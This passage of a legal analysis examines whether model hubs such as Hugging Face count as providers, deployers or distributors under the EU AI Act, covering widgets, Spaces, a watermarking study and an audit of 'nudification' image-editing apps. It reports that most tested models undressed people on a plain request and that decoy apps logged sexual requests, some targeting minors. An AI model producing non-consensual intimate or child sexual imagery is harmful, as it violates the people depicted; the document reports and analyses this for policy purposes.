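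Meyers and colleagues argue that the structure of the Act assumes a model passes from one company to the next under a contract, and does not account for platforms that offer hundreds or thousands of models. They find that none of the existing roles fits. The distributor role mainly covers AI systems rather than models. A platform can hardly be the provider of a model that is also available elsewhere, and it couldn't perform many of a provider's duties anyway. They also doubt that operating a platform amounts to supplying each component on it under Article 25.

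They mainly recommend that lawmakers set general principles for cooperation instead of prescribing fixed roles, so that every company in the chain has to share what the others need to deal with risks, especially after a product's release. They don't propose a list of duties for hubs, but platforms could help by passing on news of serious incidents, security vulnerabilities and model updates. This is a sensible job for a hub because the developer of an open model often doesn't know who uses it, while the hub at least has a page that users may come back to.

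The CERRE paper's argument that it would be strange to regulate "a pure repository platform like HuggingFace" in the same way as a commercial one is less convincing. The contrast is with the cloud catalogues of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also provide computing power. But Gorwa and Veale had already described Hugging Face's paid service for running models on its own infrastructure, and its servers run Spaces too. It would make more sense to draw the line between services, so that the same company has few duties for storing a file and more for running an app. Amazon and Microsoft, GitHub's owner, were among the CERRE members that supported the project or contributed to it, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents.

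Open-source advocates object that any new duty would be too expensive for hubs and lead them to remove too much. Gorwa and Veale accept that hubs cannot and should not examine "all the models, for all the harms, all the time", and Civitai had fewer than ten reported employees when they studied it. Cost is a weaker objection for Hugging Face, which NVIDIA is buying, than for a small competitor. A size threshold could account for this difference, provided it didn't depend only on visitor numbers.

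Better evidence supports the worry about over-removal. In 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, after a copyright complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the tool after protests and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to defend other developers. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Staff relied on a clause against political activity in the licence of an underlying project, though political satire is lawful in many countries. It is unclear whether the removal request came under official pressure.

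If a hub faced fines for distributing a non-compliant high-risk system but no penalty for deleting a lawful one, it would probably delete any model whose description mentioned a high-risk use such as recruitment. Uploaders might then describe their models more vaguely, which would make actual high-risk systems harder to find. A duty to act only after receiving a well-supported notice and giving the uploader a chance to reply carries less of this risk than a duty to check models before publication.

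None of these writers classes hubs as distributors outright. Gorwa and Veale raise the possibility but point out the conflict it would cause, while Meyers and colleagues leave it as a question. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, identifies the main actors in the value chain as foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, with no separate category for hosts.

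### The Commission's guidelines on the value chain

The Commission could settle much of this in practice through guidance. In September 2025 its AI Office told EU countries that it planned separate guidance on how the obligations would apply to different actors in the value chain, according to *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That December the Commission promised to develop the guidelines during 2026. Its list of planned documents, in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* (European Commission), includes guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, but doesn't mention hosts or repositories.

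The Commission has published other items on the list. Its draft guidelines on transparency came out on 8 May 2026 and the final version on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Its draft on high-risk classification came out on 19 May. The value-chain guidelines do not appear to have come out by early December. If they took about ten weeks from draft to final version, as the transparency guidelines did, the Commission could still finish them well before the hiring rules apply in December 2027.

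## When the hub runs the model: the case that it is a provider or deployer

A hub that runs a model does more than pass on someone else's product. Hugging Face designed the widget that lets visitors try a model on its site, and it supplies the computing power that produces the answers. It could also check requests before they reach the model and results before they reach the visitor, which it can't do when someone runs a downloaded copy.

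Under recital 97, adding a user interface can turn a model into an AI system. If an uploader publishes only weights and the hub adds the interface, the hub appears to have made the system.

### Widgets and the watermarking study

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made this argument about image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, which studies Article 50 of the Act. Article 50 requires the provider of a generative system to mark its output in a machine-readable way and the deployer to disclose deepfakes. Both duties apply to systems, not models, and open-source systems are not exempt. When an image generator is on a hub, the authorities therefore need to know who provides the system.

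Hugging Face turns the widgets on by default for public models. Uploaders keep control of the model and can change the widget's settings. Rijsbosch and colleagues thought one could argue that Hugging Face is both provider and deployer in some of these cases because it offers the interface, even though it has no control over the model. They were cautious about this, later calling the company a possible deployer "(and possibly provider)".

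The researchers tested 50 widely used image generators. Ten were on Hugging Face: the five most downloaded text-to-image models with a widget, and five trending Spaces. They used each system to generate at least two images, a neutral one of a PhD student and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then ran detection tools on the images and searched the documentation, and the code where they could get it, for signs of marking.

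| Group | Systems tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own models | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Hugging Face widgets | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Other apps and websites | 30 | 9 | 7 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

In five of the nine systems with visible labels, users could remove the label by ticking a box or paying, which leaves four systems (8%) with a label that stayed on.

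The developers of the models on Hugging Face often watermark images on their own services, but the researchers mostly found no marks when the same models ran on the hub. This supports the argument that whoever runs a model has their own responsibility, since the developer's safeguards may not be included with the weights. Ten systems are a small sample, though, and the researchers may have missed undisclosed marks or lost some metadata when saving images.

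None of the 50 systems was breaking the law at the time, because the marking rule did not yet apply. The rule now applies, and Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December. If Hugging Face is the provider of its image widgets, it must mark the images they produce or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

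A hub that runs the model is more plausibly a provider than a deployer. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, and the person using an image widget is the visitor. Rijsbosch and colleagues instead describe deployers as companies that deploy systems to end-users.

Even the provider argument is open to dispute. A provider has to market the system under its own name or trademark, but a widget's page shows both the hub's name at the top and the uploader's above the model. Hugging Face could say that the widget is only a preview of the uploader's work. An opponent could reply that the uploader never built an interface and may not have asked for one.

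Hosted inference, where a developer's program sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), is further from being an AI system. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the Commission's guidelines could treat companies that offer ready-to-use model APIs as providers of AI systems, since an API is arguably a kind of interface. That would cover Hugging Face's Inference Providers service, or the partner companies that do much of its computing. But this is a proposal, and it fits recital 97 poorly. The recital's example of a component that turns a model into a system is a *user* interface, which the customer's developers normally build themselves.

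### Who provides a Space?

The hub has a much better argument that it is not the provider of a Space. Its author writes the code, chooses the model, names the app and describes what it is for, which are the things that make someone a provider under Article 3. The hub supplies servers, as a cloud company does for its customers' websites, and people don't normally call a web host the provider of the software its customers run.

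Hugging Face does more than an ordinary web host, since it ranks Spaces in a catalogue and can switch any of them off. These powers let it control whether people can reach an app but not how the app works, so they do not make it the app's developer.

In variant C, where a firm's hiring software sends CVs to a CV-ranking Space, the Space's author is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, as long as the supply is commercial. The firm and the employer have the same roles as in variant A. The hub's machines process every CV, but the hub did not decide how to rank the applicants and does not use the ranking to hire anyone, so it is hard to classify the hub as a provider or a deployer.

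The hub could more plausibly be a supplier that needs a written agreement with the firm under Article 25(4). Unlike in variant A, the firm's product stops working if the hub's servers do, and the hub may hold records of outages and changes that the firm needs for its own compliance. The exception for open-source components probably doesn't exempt the hub, because an open licence covers the app's code, not computing time on the hub's servers. A sensible firm would want a contract anyway, because whoever made the Space could rewrite or delete it at any time.

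The answer could change if the uploader had published only a CV classifier and Hugging Face had added a widget that ranked CVs in the browser. The hub would then have supplied the part that turned the model into a system. Its best defence would be that it offers widgets for trying out models, not for recruitment. That is not very convincing when the model only ranks CVs and its card recommends it for recruitment. The hub can easily avoid the problem by not turning widgets on for such models.

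### Products under the hub's own name

There is little doubt that a hub is the provider of a product it publishes itself. GitHub sells its coding assistant, Copilot, under its own name, and Hugging Face released the SmolLM models under its own. Hugging Face has also offered HuggingChat, a chatbot that runs other developers' open models. It built the chatbot and put its name on it, so it is the provider of the chatbot, though not of those models.

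If HuggingChat, a widget and another user's Space all ran the same weights, Hugging Face would therefore clearly be the provider of the chatbot, arguably of the widget and probably not of the Space. If Hugging Face took over a user's CV-ranking Space and relaunched it as a Hugging Face recruitment tool, it would become the provider under Article 25(1).

### The AI Forensics audit

Nobody has had to test any of this on a hiring tool, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, but the question has already come up with image-editing apps. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published an investigation of how people use Hugging Face to make sexual images of others without their consent. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three separate pieces of work.

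They first looked for safeguards. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, and used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking the output, mostly with a ready-made filter that blocks explicit images, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

Next they tested the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress that person, without trying to trick the model. Seven of the nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

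Finally, they published image-editing Spaces of their own as decoys. For a week these recorded what users asked for and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, Bouchaud and Semenzin had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. Another model, Google's Gemma 4, classified them:

- 73% were sexual, or about 790 requests.
- Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women.
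- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable, such as a celebrity.

Language models did much of the classifying. The researchers checked some of Gemma's labels by hand but do not give an error rate. The code review could find only filters that developers had written into their apps, so it would have missed any built into a model or operated by the platform. It was unclear how many of the people in the pictures were real.

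Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. The figure probably is a lower bound for Spaces advertised that way, but it may be too high for ordinary image editors. People whose requests Gemini and ChatGPT refuse have a reason to try Hugging Face. The researchers also kept no account data, so someone who got the error message and reworded the request could be counted twice. Even if the true share were half as large, a hub could hardly call this use unforeseeable.

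The report draws no legal conclusions. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they want better moderation and are not accusing Hugging Face of being the source of the tools. The company's content policy already prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. Bouchaud and Semenzin showed Hugging Face their findings before publication and used some of its feedback, but they do not include its reply or mention any change it made.

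In a 5 August update to its project page *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images. It ran the prototype on Hugging Face Spaces and found that some could. A hub could do the same without reading anyone's code or relying on uploaders to describe their apps honestly.

### The ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus added both prohibitions to Article 5, and the fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

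These systems are prohibited rather than high-risk, so a conformity assessment or a CE marking cannot make them lawful. Like the CV ranker, they still raise the question of who is responsible for an app that one person wrote and a company runs. That question is already urgent for nudification apps, a year before it is for hiring tools.

Article 5 prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such systems. Under the Act, these are mainly things that providers and deployers do. Article 5 doesn't mention making a system available after someone else has placed it on the market, which is what a distributor does. Article 24 sets duties for distributors, but only for high-risk systems. So if a hub is only a distributor, the Act would oddly impose more duties on it for a CV-ranking system that lacks the required documents than for an app that digitally undresses people.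 The hub would still have to deal with notices under the DSA and orders from market surveillance authorities.

An EU-based hub that is the first to supply a foreign author's app in the EU might be placing it on the market as an importer. Recital 12 of the Omnibus, which explains the ban, discusses only providers and deployers (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

For providers, the recital limits the ban to systems intended to produce the prohibited material and systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A general image editor can therefore fall under the ban even if its author never mentions nudity.

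The recital's examples of safeguards include:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse
- filtering prompts and outputs
- restricting use and detecting abuse
- letting people report misuse and acting on the reports

Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". It is unclear how this applies to an open-source app, where anyone can copy the code and delete the few lines that call the filter.

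In practice, several parties would have to supply these safeguards. Only whoever trains the model can clean its training data. Whoever builds a Space can add filters to the app, and the hub is best placed to notice one person abusing many apps. But the legal duty falls on the provider of the system, who on Hugging Face may be a student with no moderation team.

Under the recital, safeguards could also include tracking and reporting misuse where the provider keeps effective control of a system, "for instance through a platform or a web interface". This passage concerns what someone who is already a provider should do, and it doesn't make Hugging Face the provider because the company controls the platform. It applies most naturally to a company that offers its own image generator online, and to the developer of a Space, who can update the app at any time.

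The recital is more lenient about open-source releases. When people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. It can't, for example, recall weights that thousands of people have copied. This limits what it must do afterwards, but the provider must still release the system with safeguards.

### Spaces, weights and visitors under the ban

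A developer who publishes an image-editing Space now faces considerable legal risk. If the model undresses people on a plain request and the app has no filter, the developer will struggle to show that the outcome was unforeseeable. AI Forensics' results don't prove that any Space is illegal, because it tested the models rather than the finished apps, made only one request to each model, and did so before the ban applied.

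Being classed as a deployer would make little difference to the hub. Recital 12 limits the ban on use to deployers who use a system *for the purpose of* generating the prohibited material, and excludes accidental generation. A hub that runs a general image editor for its visitors doesn't have that purpose. If the hub were the provider, it would need adequate safeguards of its own. The hub is most likely to be the provider in the case of a widget on an image-editing model, where it added the interface, and much less likely in the case of a Space.

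Whether the ban covers the visitor is disputed. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish digital rights site, reads it as covering private individuals who make such images on their home computers. The unqualified word "use" in Article 5 allows that reading, but recital 12 concerns use by deployers, and someone acting privately is not a deployer under the Act. National criminal law may still apply. If the visitor is outside the Act and the author is anonymous or abroad, the hub may be the only party the authorities can easily find, which will put pressure on them to interpret its role broadly.

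The ban is harder to apply to weights on their own. Alexandersson points out that the open-source exemption does not cover prohibited systems, but says it isn't self-evident that the ban applies to distributing weights. In the same article, however, Alexandersson treats a developer who fine-tunes an open image model to undress people as the provider of a prohibited system, and treats sharing the resulting weights as illegal. The doubt about weights is closer to the Act's text, because the ban covers only systems.

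That leaves a gap, because someone else can build a service from the weights alone. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. At least two of the sites sent users' photos to a model that they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The operators of such sites are providers of prohibited systems if their safeguards are inadequate. If one of them had downloaded the weights from a hub, that hub would be in the same position as in variant A.

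In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They propose due-diligence duties for hosts, app stores, payment providers and domain registrars. These duties would apply to hubs without their having to be classified as providers, but duties written for ordinary web hosts might not specify what a hub should check.

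### What the authorities have asked

The European Commission has started by questioning the largest platforms. According to its 2 December press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked Meta, Google Search, and Google's and Apple's app stores how they had assessed the risk of spreading nudification apps and what they were doing to prevent it. Hugging Face is not among the companies questioned.

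This doesn't mean the Commission thinks Hugging Face has done enough. It made the requests under the DSA, which has it supervise the very largest platforms and leaves most smaller ones to national regulators. The AI Act's ban has separate enforcers, the national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, and anyone can complain to them.

Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, has already referred AI Forensics' findings to the Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal online content (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, July 2026). Arcom enforces the DSA in France, so it could treat the complaint as a question of how Hugging Face handles illegal content, without deciding who the provider of a Space is.

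The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so hubs and their critics have about a month to ask it who counts as the provider of a widget or a Space.
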